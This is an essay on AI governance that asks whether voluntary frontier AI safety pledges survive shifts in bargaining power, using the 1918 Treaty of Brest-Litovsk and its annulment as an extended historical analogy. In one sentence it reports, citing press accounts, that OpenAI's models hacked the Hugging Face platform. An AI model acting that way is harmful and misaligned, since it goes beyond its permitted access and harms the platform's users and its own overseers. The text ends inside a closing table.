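# Do AI safety pledges made under pressure survive a shift in bargaining power? The test of the Brest-Litovsk treaty, annulled in 1918

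## The question, and the pledges it concerns

People, companies and states sometimes make promises they would rather not make, because refusing would be worse for them. When their alternatives improve, they lose their original reason for keeping the promise, so if it lasts, it must be for another reason. On 3 March 1918 Soviet Russia signed the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk with Germany and its allies, giving up a large area of western territory to halt a German advance that its army could not stop. On 13 November, two days after Germany's armistice with the western powers, the Soviet government declared the treaty void.

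Since 2023, frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, to guard them against theft and, in some cases, to hold a model back if they cannot make it safe enough. Most of these promises had no legal force when the companies made them, and governments had asked for several of them. It is therefore reasonable to ask whether the promises would outlast the pressure behind them or be abandoned once it eased, as the treaty was in 1918. The comparison is only suggestive, because a company policy differs from a peace treaty and the treaty is a single case.

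### Pledges, pressure and bargaining power

In this report, a *pledge* is a developer's public promise about safety that no law required when the developer made it. For example, sixteen companies pledged in May 2024 to publish rules for handling severe risks. The timing matters because a law may later require what developers first promised voluntarily. California's Senate Bill 53 now obliges large frontier developers to write such rules, publish them and comply with them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and tracks these documents, quotes the bill in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A company that published its rules in 2023 therefore made a pledge, while one that first does so in 2026 may only be complying with the California law. The provisions METR quotes still let each company define its own danger thresholds, so much of the content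 remains voluntary.

*Duress* is pressure that leaves a party no acceptable alternative to agreeing. Russia was under duress in March 1918, when German troops were advancing and it had no force able to stop them. Probably no AI pledge meets this standard. A company that declined to sign in 2023 risked bad publicity and perhaps a harsher law later, which are much milder threats than invasion. "Pressure" is therefore the safer word for most of the AI cases.

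*Bargaining power* is a party's ability to get the terms it wants, and it depends on how well each side would do without an agreement. If a government agency relies on one developer's model and has no substitute, that developer can refuse terms that a company with three close competitors would have to accept. Bargaining power can therefore shift just because the weaker party finds an alternative, even if the stronger party has lost none of its strength.

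*Competitive pressure* is the loss a developer expects if it slows down or spends on safety while its rivals do not. A company that tests a model for four extra months while a rival sells an equally good one loses the customers who buy from the rival in that time.

Finally, *revocation* means openly withdrawing or rewriting a promise, as distinct from breaking it while it stands. A developer that has promised a safety report with every new model revokes the pledge if it publishes a new policy without that promise. Releasing a model with no report while the old policy is still on its website would break the pledge instead. The Soviet declaration of November 1918 was a very public revocation.

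The distinction matters for AI because many pledges allow the developer to change them. METR found that all twelve of the company frameworks it compared in December 2025 contained some provision for updating. METR's *Published company policies*, an index of these documents, lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from v1.0 in September 2023 to v3.4. Not every new version is weaker, but a developer could in principle abandon much of what it had promised through permitted revisions, and an audit that looked only for breaches would find none.

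### How a safety framework works

The most detailed pledges are *safety frameworks*, in which a developer publishes rules linking dangerous capabilities in a model to safeguards. The core rule has the form "if a model can do X, we will do Y first". Anthropic (2026) called such rules "conditional, or if-then, commitments" when it explained the third version of its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In its example from biology, if a model knew enough to help make dangerous weapons, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy.

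The developer first writes down a threshold. One of Anthropic's, in the version METR excerpted in 2025, was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer then tests each new model, ideally in a way that draws out everything it can do, since a weak test would make the model seem further from the threshold than it is. If a model reaches the threshold, the safeguards are required, and the developer holds the model back until they are ready.

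OpenAI's framework has two such steps. The company promises not to deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and at the "Critical" level it also requires safeguards during development, even if it plans no release. Rules of this kind have had effects. In May 2025, Anthropic switched on its stricter set of safeguards for relevant models, including classifiers, which are programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs.

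It is harder to tell whether the "if" condition has been met than the rule suggests. Anthropic reported that some models had come close to its thresholds and that it could not say whether they had crossed them. The models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models had arrived before the results were ready. Anthropic says it applied the safeguards anyway in such cases. A developer under more strain, or less inclined to apply safeguards, could decide from the same unclear evidence that they were not required.

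A company has to do little on the day it announces an if-then rule, because the harder obligations come later, if ever. This delay is a large part of the rule's appeal. It also makes the 1918 case relevant, because the company makes the promise under one balance of bargaining power and may have to honour it under another.

The frameworks also differ in how much they require of the company. Of the twelve METR reviewed, eleven covered the security of model weights and nine set capability thresholds. Nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development, which is probably the greatest sacrifice a developer can promise in a race.

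### The main sets of pledges

- **July 2023, the White House commitments.** Seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight voluntary commitments. These included internal and external red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, along with protection of unreleased weights and public reports on what new models could and could not do. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limited the promises about particular models to those more powerful than anything then on release. Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).
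- **From September 2023, the developers' own frameworks.** Anthropic published first. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed by the time of the Seoul summit, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) records, and by December 2025 twelve companies had frameworks.
- **May 2024, the Seoul commitments.** Sixteen companies, from the United States, China, South Korea, France and elsewhere, promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they also undertook not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. The same text lets their approaches "evolve", provided that they publish their reasons.
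- **September 2026, the White House accord.** Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a short document on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. It created no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported.

The Seoul promise is the strongest on paper, because it covers cases in which a company would not build a system. But each company sets its own thresholds for the promise, with input from governments and other "trusted actors".

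The two White House texts treat the law differently. In 2023 the administration called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies said they intended to keep them until regulation covered substantially the same issues. If that regulation never comes, pledges meant to be temporary will have to operate without legal backing for much longer than intended. The 2026 accord acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law, but its signatories committed to them regardless.

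### What produces pledges and what wears them down

A developer faces two pressures that are easy to confuse. Safety pressure pushes it to make promises about safety and to keep them. This pressure comes from governments, public alarm, the company's own staff and concern for its reputation. Competitive pressure makes those promises harder to keep.

Pressure for safety is easy to find in the record. In July 2023, the White House fact sheet *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced that the administration had "secured" the commitments, and also that it was drafting an executive order and would pursue legislation. Three years later, Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, wrote that President Trump had "extracted" the new accord after an alarming run of AI safety failures. Pressure from reputation is less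 visible. Anthropic hoped that its 2023 framework would start a "race to the top" in which other companies adopted similar policies, and it says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within a few months. Rivalry therefore does not always work against pledges, because companies can also compete to look careful.

Competitive pressure is harder to document, because few companies admit to it. When Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, it separated the measures it would take regardless of what others did from those it recommended for the whole industry. It cited ambiguous test results, an anti-regulatory political climate and safeguards that one company would find very hard to put in place alone. This comes close to saying that rivals' behaviour limits what a careful developer can do, though Anthropic did not quite admit that it feared falling behind. Outsiders have been more direct.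 Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center on "race dynamics that are driving unsafe decision-making".

In 1918 a single threat, the German army, produced the promise, and the promise ended when that threat was removed. An AI pledge can also fail while the pressure for safety remains at full strength. A developer might drop a pledge because a rival had just released something better, even if public alarm were at its height and the government as insistent as ever. Anyone who watched only for the coercer to weaken, as in 1918, would miss this kind of failure.

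Both pressures can come from the same place. Basu summed up the terms of the 2026 accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*", which is an instruction both to hurry and to be careful. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and the industry's best-known advocate of a slower pace, told reporters after signing that everyone had to work together to win the AI race "and win safely". A government that turns from safety towards competitiveness, as Anthropic thinks the American one has done, reduces the pressure to be careful and increases the pressure to hurry.

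### Who stands where Russia stood

Drawing lessons about AI from the Brest-Litovsk treaty requires deciding which party corresponds to Russia and which to Germany. There are at least three ways to do this.

| Match | Who is coerced | Who coerces | What a shift in power would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government and developer | The developer | A government that can legislate, sue or withhold contracts | The government loses interest in regulating, or comes to depend on the developer's models |
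| Developer and rival developer | The developer that would rather go slower | Rivals that keep going | The rivals stumble or accept the same limits, or the slower developer gains a lead it can afford to spend on safety |
| Public or staff and developer | The developer | Employees who can resign or speak out; customers and voters who can turn against it | Alarm fades, or the company can more easily replace the people who object |

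The government is the natural first choice for Germany's role, since it is the outside power that wants a promise and the developer gives it. But its threat was weaker than that of Germany, which had divisions in the field. In 2023 the White House could issue an executive order, but it needed Congress for legislation. In 2026 Trump opposed federal legislation, and Duball notes that nobody announced any means of enforcing the accord, which the president called "morally binding".

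If a rival developer takes Germany's place in the analogy, the treaty's lesson may be reversed. Germany forced Soviet Russia to accept the treaty, and Russia annulled it in November 1918 once that pressure lifted. A rival's progress pushes a developer to abandon a safety pledge rather than make one, so the pledge becomes easier to keep when the pressure eases. A developer that pulled well ahead of its rivals would then be more likely to honour its pledges, at least as far as competition is concerned.

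Staff and the public are a looser kind of coercer, with many members and no common command. Their power can go unused for a long time. Duball relays a *New York Times* report that OpenAI employees had raised concerns about model security months before the company's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that executives had ignored them. The hack set off the latest push for safety commitments. On that account, the warnings had little force until the accident, and it is unclear how long such force lasts once the accident is out of the news.

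The three are compatible, and all of them seem to have been true in September 2026. How well each one fits depends partly on whether Russia kept to the treaty only because of the German army, or for some reason that might have survived the army's defeat.

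## How Russia came to sign at Brest-Litovsk, and how far it complied

The Bolsheviks seized power in Petrograd on 7 November 1917 and called for a general peace the next day. Russia's wartime allies ignored the call. The Central Powers (Germany, Austria-Hungary, the Ottoman Empire and Bulgaria) answered readily, because peace in the east would free troops for the west. On 15 December the two sides agreed an armistice that either could end with seven days' notice. Treaty talks began a week later at Brest-Litovsk, in the fortress where the German eastern command had its headquarters.

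The talks soon stalled over territory. Schattenberg (2014), in *Brest-Litovsk, Treaty of*, describes six days of polite exchanges in which both delegations invoked national self-determination and each concluded from it that the other side's troops should leave Russia's occupied western regions. On 7 January Leon Trotsky, the commissar for foreign affairs, took over the Russian delegation. His task was to keep the talks going until revolution broke out abroad or the Allies joined in.

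Stalling made sense only if time was on Russia's side. Mass strikes in Austria and Germany in January, and street fighting in Berlin, gave some reason to think it was. But the Russian army was falling apart, and the Germans knew it.

### The argument among the Bolsheviks

By 20 January Vladimir Lenin, the head of the Soviet government, had decided that Russia should sign. (Dates here follow the western calendar, which ran thirteen days ahead of Russia's until February 1918.) In *On The History Of The Question Of The Unfortunate Peace* (1918), he argued that the government needed at least several months to defeat its opponents at home, and that the army could not protect it in the meantime. The soldiers were exhausted and badly supplied, the horses were unfit to pull the guns, and nobody could defend the coast between Riga and Reval, now Tallinn. Lenin accepted that fighting on might not ruin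 the Soviet government if revolution came to Germany within three or four months. If it came later, defeat would force Russia into a worse peace, which some other government would sign. Since nobody could predict the date, he refused to stake the government's survival on it. He compared signing to workers returning to work on the employer's terms after losing a strike.

Some of Lenin's colleagues objected that signing would break the party's promise to wage a revolutionary war against the capitalist powers. Lenin replied that the party had promised only to prepare for such a war, not to start one regardless of whether it could be fought. So the debate over a forced promise was partly about how conditional an earlier, voluntary promise had been.

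The Left Communists, whose best-known leader was Nikolai Bukharin, wanted to fight. They made their fullest case against the final terms in March, in a minority resolution printed in the Seventh Bolshevik Party Congress' *Resolutions for Peace and War* (1918). They accepted that the old army was finished, and planned to start with guerrilla warfare and let a socialist army grow out of the fighting. They denied that the treaty would give Russia any respite, because it would cut the centre of the revolution off from the regions that supplied its industry, forbid propaganda abroad and disarm the country. They disagreed with Lenin mainly about who would gain more from a pause. Lenin thought a few quiet months would let the government rebuild, while they thought the terms would leave it weaker when the next attack came.

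Trotsky's plan was to stop fighting and sign nothing. He agreed that Russia needed peace, but he worried about the effect on German workers if the Bolsheviks appeared to abandon them, according to a rather partisan note in the online edition of Lenin's *Speeches At The Evening Sitting* (1922). Refusing to sign would show them that the Bolsheviks had made no bargain with the Kaiser. By 17 February the Central Committee, the party's ruling body, agreed that Russia would have to make peace if Germany attacked and there was no sign of revolution there. Trotsky seems to have underestimated how much more Russia would then have to give up for peace.

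Lenin lost the first votes. His motion got only 15 votes at a meeting of party leaders on 21 January, attended by about sixty people, according to his biographer Cliff. Three days later the Central Committee backed Trotsky's plan by 9 votes to 7, but it also voted 12 to 1 for Lenin's proposal to drag out the talks for as long as possible.

### From "no war, no peace" to the ultimatum

Trotsky announced the plan at Brest-Litovsk on 10 February. *No Peace and No War* (Trotsky, Bitsenko and colleagues, 1918) rejected the German terms but declared the war over and announced orders for full demobilisation. Russia gave up what little ability it still had to threaten resistance and got no promise in exchange. Lenin admitted two weeks later, in his *Report at the Meeting Of The All-Russia C.E.C* (1918), that many in the leadership had been confident that conditions in Germany would rule out an attack.

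On the evening of 16 February the German command gave notice that the armistice would end at noon on the 18th, less than two days later instead of the required seven. Russia protested and got no reply, according to the editors' notes to Lenin's *Statements Made At The Morning Sitting Of The Central Committee* (1928). Germany had therefore broken the armistice before Russia signed the treaty. Erich Ludendorff, the dominant figure in the German high command, saw an opportunity in the Baltic, according to Austria-Forum's *The First World War*, and German troops went on to occupy all of Livonia and Estonia, roughly today's Estonia and northern Latvia. Austria-Hungary stayed out of the advance.

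On the morning of 18 February the Central Committee voted 7 to 6 against Lenin's proposal to offer peace. The Germans took the town of Dvinsk that day, and in the evening the committee accepted the proposal by 7 to 6 (7 to 5 in some accounts). Lenin was already prepared to accept harsher terms than those of January. He told the evening meeting that Russia could also give up Finland, Livonia and Estonia without losing the revolution.

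The German reply was dated 21 February, and the Central Committee met to consider it on the 23rd. In *Germany's New Peace Terms*, the German foreign minister, Kühlmann (1918), gave Russia 48 hours to accept, three days to sign at Brest-Litovsk and two weeks to ratify. According to *German Terms of Peace* (1918), a report from Amsterdam in the *Rangitikei Advocate and Manawatu Argus*, Germany now regarded its earlier proposals as annulled. The table compares the January terms, as Lenin summarised them, with the two later versions.

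| Subject | January | Ultimatum of 21 February | Treaty of 3 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltic and Poland | Germany keeps the land its army already occupies | Russian troops also leave the rest of Livonia and Estonia, and German police move in | As in the ultimatum |
| Ukraine and Finland | No demand in Lenin's summary | Russian troops leave both; Russia makes peace with Ukraine | As in the ultimatum, with added terms on Finnish ports and the Åland Islands |
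| Ottoman frontier | Russia leaves the land it has occupied | Russia helps restore eastern Anatolia to the Ottoman Empire | Russia also withdraws from Kars, Ardahan and Batum |
| Army | No demand in Lenin's summary | Full demobilisation, including new units | As in the ultimatum |
| Money | About three billion roubles, presented as the cost of keeping prisoners | No sum named | Both sides renounce war costs; separate treaties deal with prisoners |

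Not every term grew harsher. The ultimatum banned propaganda only by Russia, for instance, while the treaty banned it by both sides. But the territorial terms got worse for Russia each time, and by Lenin's account the Germans also captured guns, shells and food worth millions during their advance.

It is less certain that signing on 10 February would have saved the Baltic provinces. Johannes Kriege, the Foreign Office lawyer who handled the later negotiations for Germany, said privately in August that the army would have broken the treaty to detach Estonia and Livonia if the diplomats had not obtained them by agreement. A record of the conversation is printed in Baumgart, *Die "geschäftliche Behandlung" des Berliner Ergänzungsvertrags vom 27. August 1918*, a study of how the German government handled the August agreement. Kriege was defending his own work, so he had a motive to exaggerate.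 Still, a weaker party has little reason to sign early if the stronger one will take what it wants anyway.

### The votes and the signature

On 23 February Lenin threatened to resign from both the government and the Central Committee unless the Committee accepted the ultimatum. Seven members voted to sign, four voted against, including Bukharin, and four abstained. Some accounts give only three votes against, but Lenin's *Speeches at a Meeting of the C.C.* (1922) lists the voters by name, so its count is safer. Trotsky, who was giving up the foreign ministry over the decision, abstained. If all four abstainers had voted against, the proposal would have lost by 8 to 7.

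The Central Executive Committee, the standing parliament of the soviets, met at three the next morning and accepted the terms by 116 votes to 85, with 26 abstentions. Lenin's editors give those figures, as does the American ambassador's telegram of the same day, *The Ambassador in Russia (Francis) to the Secretary of State* (Francis, 1918). Francis also reported that the Bolshevik members had split 72 to 26 among themselves, with 12 abstaining, and then voted solidly for acceptance. The Bolshevik vote was solid partly because most of the Left Communists did not vote and left the hall during the voting. The acceptance went to Berlin by telegraph at six.

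Grigory Sokolnikov, who led the delegation that went to sign, had at first refused to go and threatened to leave the Central Committee, as the minutes in Lenin's collected works record. At Brest-Litovsk on 1 March he declared that Germany was dictating the peace "at the point of the sword". In Sokolnikov's *Statement by Sokolnikov at Brest-Litovsk on a Dictated Peace* (1918) he pointed out that the three-day limit left no time to examine the terms and that German troops were still advancing. He then offered to sign the next day. By refusing to discuss the details he gave up any chance of improving them, but he also put on record that Russia was submitting rather than agreeing. (Whether such pressure makes a treaty void is a legal question.)

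The Fourth Congress of Soviets ratified the treaty in mid-March by 784 votes to 261, with 115 abstentions, according to the notes to Lenin's *Extraordinary Fourth All-Russia Congress Of Soviets* (1918). Those figures add up to 1,160, but 1,232 delegates had a vote. The Left Communists refused to take part, which probably accounts for much of the gap. The Left Socialist-Revolutionaries, the Bolsheviks' coalition partners, left the government in protest.

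### What Russia gave up

By Schattenberg's count, Russia lost eighteen provinces and almost 30 per cent of its pre-war population. Other estimates of the population loss range from a quarter to about a third. According to one widely repeated set of figures, Russia also lost 54 per cent of the old empire's industrial land, 89 per cent of its coalfields and 26 per cent of its railways.

The treaty, as reproduced in the Marxists Internet Archive's *The Peace of Brest-Litovsk* (1918), also restricted what the Soviet government could do in the territory it kept. Article 5 required it to demobilise the whole army, including the units it had just begun to form, and to disarm its warships or keep them in port. Article 2 barred each side from agitation or propaganda against the other's government and institutions. This restricted the Bolsheviks more than it would have most governments, because they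 were counting on revolution in Germany to rescue them and propaganda was one of the few means they had of hastening it.

Germany renewed its demand for money in supplementary treaties signed in Berlin on 27 August. The American embassy in London sent Washington a translation in Page's *The Ambassador in Great Britain (Page) to the Secretary of State* (1918). Russia agreed to pay six billion marks for losses its measures had caused Germans. Of this, 1.5 billion was due in gold and banknotes, 1 billion in goods and 2.5 billion in bonds. A special agreement would settle the last billion if Ukraine and Finland did not take it over. Baumgart's breakdown of the German claims includes the cost of keeping Russian prisoners, so Germany had revived part of its January demand. Russia also renounced sovereignty over Estonia and Livonia and accepted German recognition of Georgia.

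In return, Russia got more than it had in March. Germany promised to support no more breakaway states beyond those the treaties already provided for, to supply coal from the occupied Donets basin in exchange for oil, and to withdraw from land east of the river Berezina in stages as Russia paid.

### What the signers meant by it

On 7 March, four days after the signing, Lenin told the party congress that the treaty was a way to gain time. In *Extracts from Lenin's Speech to the Seventh Congress* (1918), he called peace "a breathing space between wars" and said he would sign a treaty a hundred times more humiliating to gain a few days to evacuate Petrograd. His precedent was the Peace of Tilsit, which Napoleon imposed on Prussia in 1807. He also conceded that Russia had already broken the new treaty "thirty or forty times".

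That line, which historians and polemicists like to quote, is weak evidence of how often Russia broke the treaty. The number is plainly rhetorical, and under Article 14 the treaty took effect only on ratification, which was still a week away. The speech gives one concrete example, that Russia was sending arms, but no troops, to the revolutionaries in Finland. The speech is much better evidence of intention, because in it Lenin told the people who had to approve the terms that he expected to evade them.

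The congress went further in a secret resolution which, according to the text on the Marxists Internet Archive, authorised the Central Committee to denounce all peace treaties with "imperialist and bourgeois states" at any moment and to declare war on those states. Lenin wanted everyone in the hall to sign a promise to keep it secret, and the party published the text only in January 1919. He added that the authorisation did not mean breaking the treaties now. "Everything depends on the relationship of forces", he said in *Speeches Against Trotsky's Amendments to the Resolution on War and Peace*. The party had thus authorised the annulment of November 1918 eight months in advance, before Russia ratified the treaty.

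The Germans could guess all of this from public statements. At the Congress of Soviets, Boris Kamkov, a Left Socialist-Revolutionary, asked whether Russia would observe the treaty. Lenin answered, in a speech that *Pravda* printed, that the question would be charming from a three-year-old.

### What Russia delivered and what it evaded

Russia carried out the terms that had a deadline or that German troops were in place to enforce. It signed and ratified the treaty on schedule and gave up the western territories, most of which German troops already held. The old army, which had already been breaking up, dissolved.

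Russia did not comply with the requirement to demobilise its new army. "The treaty can be interpreted, and we shall interpret it", Lenin had told the Central Committee on 23 February, while arguing that Russia should prepare for a revolutionary war. The resolution that ratified the treaty called on the country to restore its military strength and to train all adolescents and adults of both sexes. By August Germany had apparently stopped insisting on demobilisation, since the supplementary treaty obliged Russia to expel the Allied forces that had landed in the north, which it could hardly have done without an army.

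Judging by its own resolutions, Russia never seriously kept to the ban on propaganda. The same resolution that ratified the treaty included a promise to do everything possible for the international socialist movement. Article 6 required Russia to make peace with Ukraine at once, yet the August text still refers to that peace as a future event. Lenin had mentioned financial aid to "the Ukrainians" on 8 March, presumably meaning the Bolsheviks' allies there.

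Russia's gold payments are the best-documented part of its compliance. The August agreement set five instalments between 10 September and 31 December, totalling 245,564 kilograms. Baumgart found that two shipments reached Germany in September, and put them at about 83,000 kilograms. *Russian gold*, a study of what became of the tsarist reserve, gives 93,536. This is exactly the sum of the first two scheduled instalments, so it may confirm that they were paid in full or may simply have been calculated from the schedule. But *Russian gold* also values the payment at 120.4 million roubles, which is about 93,200 kilograms at the rouble's pre-war gold content, so the higher figure is probably right. The sources also disagree about the banknotes. *Russian gold* gives about 300 million roubles, but the two instalments called for about 205 million, which fits Baumgart's valuation. On any of these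 figures, Russia paid less than a tenth of the six billion marks.

Private German owners did worse than the German state. According to research that Baumgart cites, Russia recognised and paid 107 claims for bank deposits, worth just under ten million roubles. It returned few of the warehouses, merchant ships and safe-deposit boxes.

### What Germany and the Ottoman Empire breached

Germany's own compliance was poor. Article 6 provided for a German police force in Estonia and Livonia, but Baumgart finds that Germany ran a military administration there instead. German troops also occupied the Black Sea coast and the Don region, contrary to the treaty. In August the German government partly conceded this by recognising Russia's ownership of warships that German forces had seized after the peace and accepting that it owed compensation for seized stores.

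The German government did not fully control its generals, which was part of the trouble. Kriege described the August treaties as a kind of protection against the German military, and remarked that the generals behaved more wildly in the east the worse things went for them in the west. He hurried the ratification, fearing what they might do before it was complete. Because of the haste, the financial agreement never received the approval it needed from the Reichstag, the German parliament, though the government began to carry it out.

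Ottoman troops marched past the three districts named in the treaty into Russian Armenia and on towards Baku and its oil. Germany was displeased by its ally's advance and armed German prisoners of war in Georgia to hold railway stations against the Ottoman troops. People died before those troops drew back. In a confidential note of 27 August, the German government promised to press the Ottomans to withdraw behind a line short of Baku.

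Because both sides broke the treaty, it is hard to tell which Russian evasions were bad faith and which were retaliation. Lenin's speeches suggest that Russia would have evaded the treaty even if Germany had complied, since he announced his intentions before most of the German breaches took place.

### What held the kept terms in place

Russia signed the treaty and surrendered territory because it feared the German army. In March 1918 Lenin expected the next German advance to reach Petrograd. Fear was less effective in making Russia comply with terms that Germany could not easily monitor or enforce from outside, and Russia evaded those terms, which covered propaganda, military training and help to revolutionaries abroad.

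German strength also does not fully explain the gold. Russia agreed to the six billion marks in late August, when Germany was already losing in the west and a month before its leaders admitted defeat. Germany still had an army in the east, but it was now also offering to return occupied land with each payment of gold, and its troops did leave some districts east of the Berezina after the September shipments. This part of the agreement came closer than anything in the March treaty to an exchange that both sides had reason to continue.

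The two governments had also come to share some enemies. Joffe, the Soviet envoy in Berlin, recorded in a secret note that Germany would move against General Alexeyev, a leader of the anti-Bolshevik forces in the civil war, and that Russia in turn would not resist if Germany attacked the Allied troops in the north (Joffe 1926, *Secret Protocol to the German-Soviet Supplementary Treaties of 27 August 1918*). For a few weeks, the army that had imposed the treaty was also of some use to the Bolsheviks. Baumgart thinks the Bolshevik negotiators were only feigning loyalty, and they may well have been, but for the moment the Bolsheviks had good reasons to pay.

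All of these reasons depended on German troops staying in the east, able to advance, withdraw or fight someone else. By 31 October, when the third instalment of gold fell due, Germany had been seeking an armistice from the Allies for about four weeks. Neither count of the gold is high enough to include a third shipment.

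## The annulment of November 1918, and what outlived it

Germany made peace with Russia partly to free troops for an attack in the west, and the failure of that attack decided what became of the treaty. Victor Serge's *Year One of the Russian Revolution* describes two large German advances in the spring of 1918, one of up to fifty kilometres towards Amiens and one of about forty to the river Marne. Serge joined the Bolsheviks in 1919 and wrote as a defender of Lenin's policy. Neither advance broke the Allies, and by then about 300,000 American soldiers were arriving each month. The last offensive, on 15 July, failed within a day. On 8 August an Allied attack led by tanks shattered the German Second Army. Ludendorff later recalled that retreating soldiers had shouted "Strike-breakers!" at a fresh division on its way to the front.

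Historians disagree about whether the treaty contributed to Germany's defeat. It released hundreds of thousands of experienced troops for the spring attack, but Germany then had to occupy what it had won. Estimates of the occupying force range from Serge's 22 divisions to more than a million men, and some Germans later blamed the occupation for the failure in France. Serge also notes that the divisions in the east consisted of reservists, so they would probably have added less to the attack than their numbers suggest.

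Germany's allies signed armistices first: Bulgaria on 29 September, the Ottoman Empire on 30 October and Austria-Hungary on 3 November. Germany had asked President Wilson for one on 4 October.

The Bolsheviks saw at once what was happening but still did not cancel the treaty. In a letter read out in Moscow on 3 October, which Serge reprints, Lenin called for an army of three million men and a store of grain for the coming German revolution. He also warned that Germany and the Allies might yet combine against Soviet Russia. On 22 October he told another meeting that the Soviet government had never been in such danger. Russia was gaining power over Germany, but Germany's defeat would also free the Allies to act against the Bolsheviks.

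At the end of October German sailors mutinied at Kiel, and the revolt spread. Joffe's embassy in Berlin had been handing out revolutionary literature for months, in breach of the treaty's ban on propaganda. On 4 November a Soviet courier's crate broke open at a Berlin railway station and spilled its leaflets, which the German police may well have arranged. Germany expelled Joffe and his staff the next day. On 9 November the Kaiser's rule ended and the Social Democrat Friedrich Ebert took over the government. Sokolnikov (1920), in *La Paix de Brest-Litovsk*, recalled that the German negotiators had mocked the Bolsheviks for basing their diplomacy on a German revolution, which came almost nine months after Russia had needed it.

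### The acts that ended the treaty

Russia broke first with the Ottoman Empire, whose troops had kept advancing past the treaty frontier and captured Baku in mid-September. The Soviet note declaring the treaty void between the two countries is usually dated 20 September. But according to one account, Joffe delivered the formal declaration in Berlin in early October, after the Ottoman government had failed to answer a demand for compensation. The Evening Post's *Brest Litovsk Treaty* (1918), a cable from London dated 6 October, gave the occupation of Baku as the reason for the break. According to the Taihape Daily Times' *Russia* (1918), the Berlin socialist paper *Vorwärts* thought the break put Russia back at war with the Ottoman Empire, and with Germany too if Germany helped its ally.

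No such war followed, and the break was less final than it looked. The Ottoman ambassador in Berlin had proposed a protocol under which Ottoman troops would withdraw to the Brest-Litovsk frontier. In their *Telegram to A. A. Joffe* of 7 October 1918, Lenin and Sverdlov (1957) refused to sign unless Baku passed to the Soviet authorities. So even after denouncing the treaty, the Bolsheviks were still bargaining over a return to its frontier. They also left the agreement with Germany in place, and had sent Germany its gold in September.

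The Allies acted next, through the *Armistice with Germany* (1918), which German delegates signed in the early hours of 11 November. Clause XV annulled the treaties of Brest-Litovsk and Bucharest (the second of which Germany had imposed on Romania) along with their supplements. The British version in Hansard (1918) has "abandonment" instead of "annulment". "Abandonment" is more exact, because Germany could give up its own rights under the Brest-Litovsk treaty, but Russia was not a party to the armistice. The Allies made Germany renounce the treaty two days before Russia declared it void, and reference works still differ on which act ended it.

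Two other clauses mattered to Russia. Clause XII required German troops to leave former Russian territory, but only when the Allies thought "the moment suitable", given conditions there. This let the Allies keep a German army between themselves and the Bolsheviks. Trotsky (1919), in *Order Out of Chaos*, accused them of also demanding that the remaining German forces fight Soviet Russia. Clause XIX required Germany to hand over the gold that Russia had paid, which the Allies would hold in trust until the peace, and it never went back to Moscow.

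On 13 November the Central Executive Committee issued its own decree, addressed to the peoples of Russia and the inhabitants of the occupied lands. The committee declared the March treaty and the August supplement void in every point, and singled out the promises to pay an indemnity and give up territory. The Presidential Library's *Treaty of Brest-Litovsk* lists an archive copy of the decree, filed with reports from the committee's propaganda department and telegrams spreading the news of the annulment.

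The committee justified the annulment on political grounds. It argued that the government of Wilhelm II had forced the peace on Russia to strangle the Soviet republic and exploit its neighbours, and that this government's last act had been to expel the Soviet embassy. It said that German and Russian revolutionaries had together ended the peace. The committee promised self-determination to the working people of the lost territories and invited the workers of Germany and Austria-Hungary to negotiate a new settlement. It did not mention the armistice or list German breaches. It also announced that the insurgent German workers had called the embassy back, but Ebert's government did not let Joffe return.

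In the Treaty of Versailles of June 1919, Germany accepted the annulment of Brest-Litovsk a second time and promised to respect the independence of all the territories that had belonged to the Russian Empire. The Allies also reserved Russia's right to claim reparations from Germany. Russia gave up that right at Rapallo in April 1922, when it and Germany renounced all claims on each other for war costs and war damage.

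### What happened to each term

Cancelling the treaty did not return the land to Russia. Article 3 of the *Treaty of Brest Litovsk* (1918) ended Russian sovereignty west of an agreed line and left Germany and Austria-Hungary to decide the future of the territories. By 13 November neither power could do so, and the decision passed to whoever had troops in each place.

| Subject | Russia's obligation | Where it stood by 1922 |
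|---|---|---|
| Finland | Withdraw its troops | Independent; Russia made peace in October 1920 |
| Poland | Give up sovereignty | Independent; the Peace of Riga fixed the border in March 1921 |
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | Give up control | Independent; Russia recognised all three in 1920 |
| Ukraine | Withdraw and make peace with its government | Mostly under Soviet rule, with the west in Polish hands |
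| Belarus | Leave most of it under German occupation | Divided between Soviet rule and Poland |
| Kars, Ardahan and Batum | Withdraw | Turkey held Kars and Ardahan; most of Batum went to Soviet Georgia |
| Indemnity | Pay six billion marks | Less than a tenth paid; the rest never collected |

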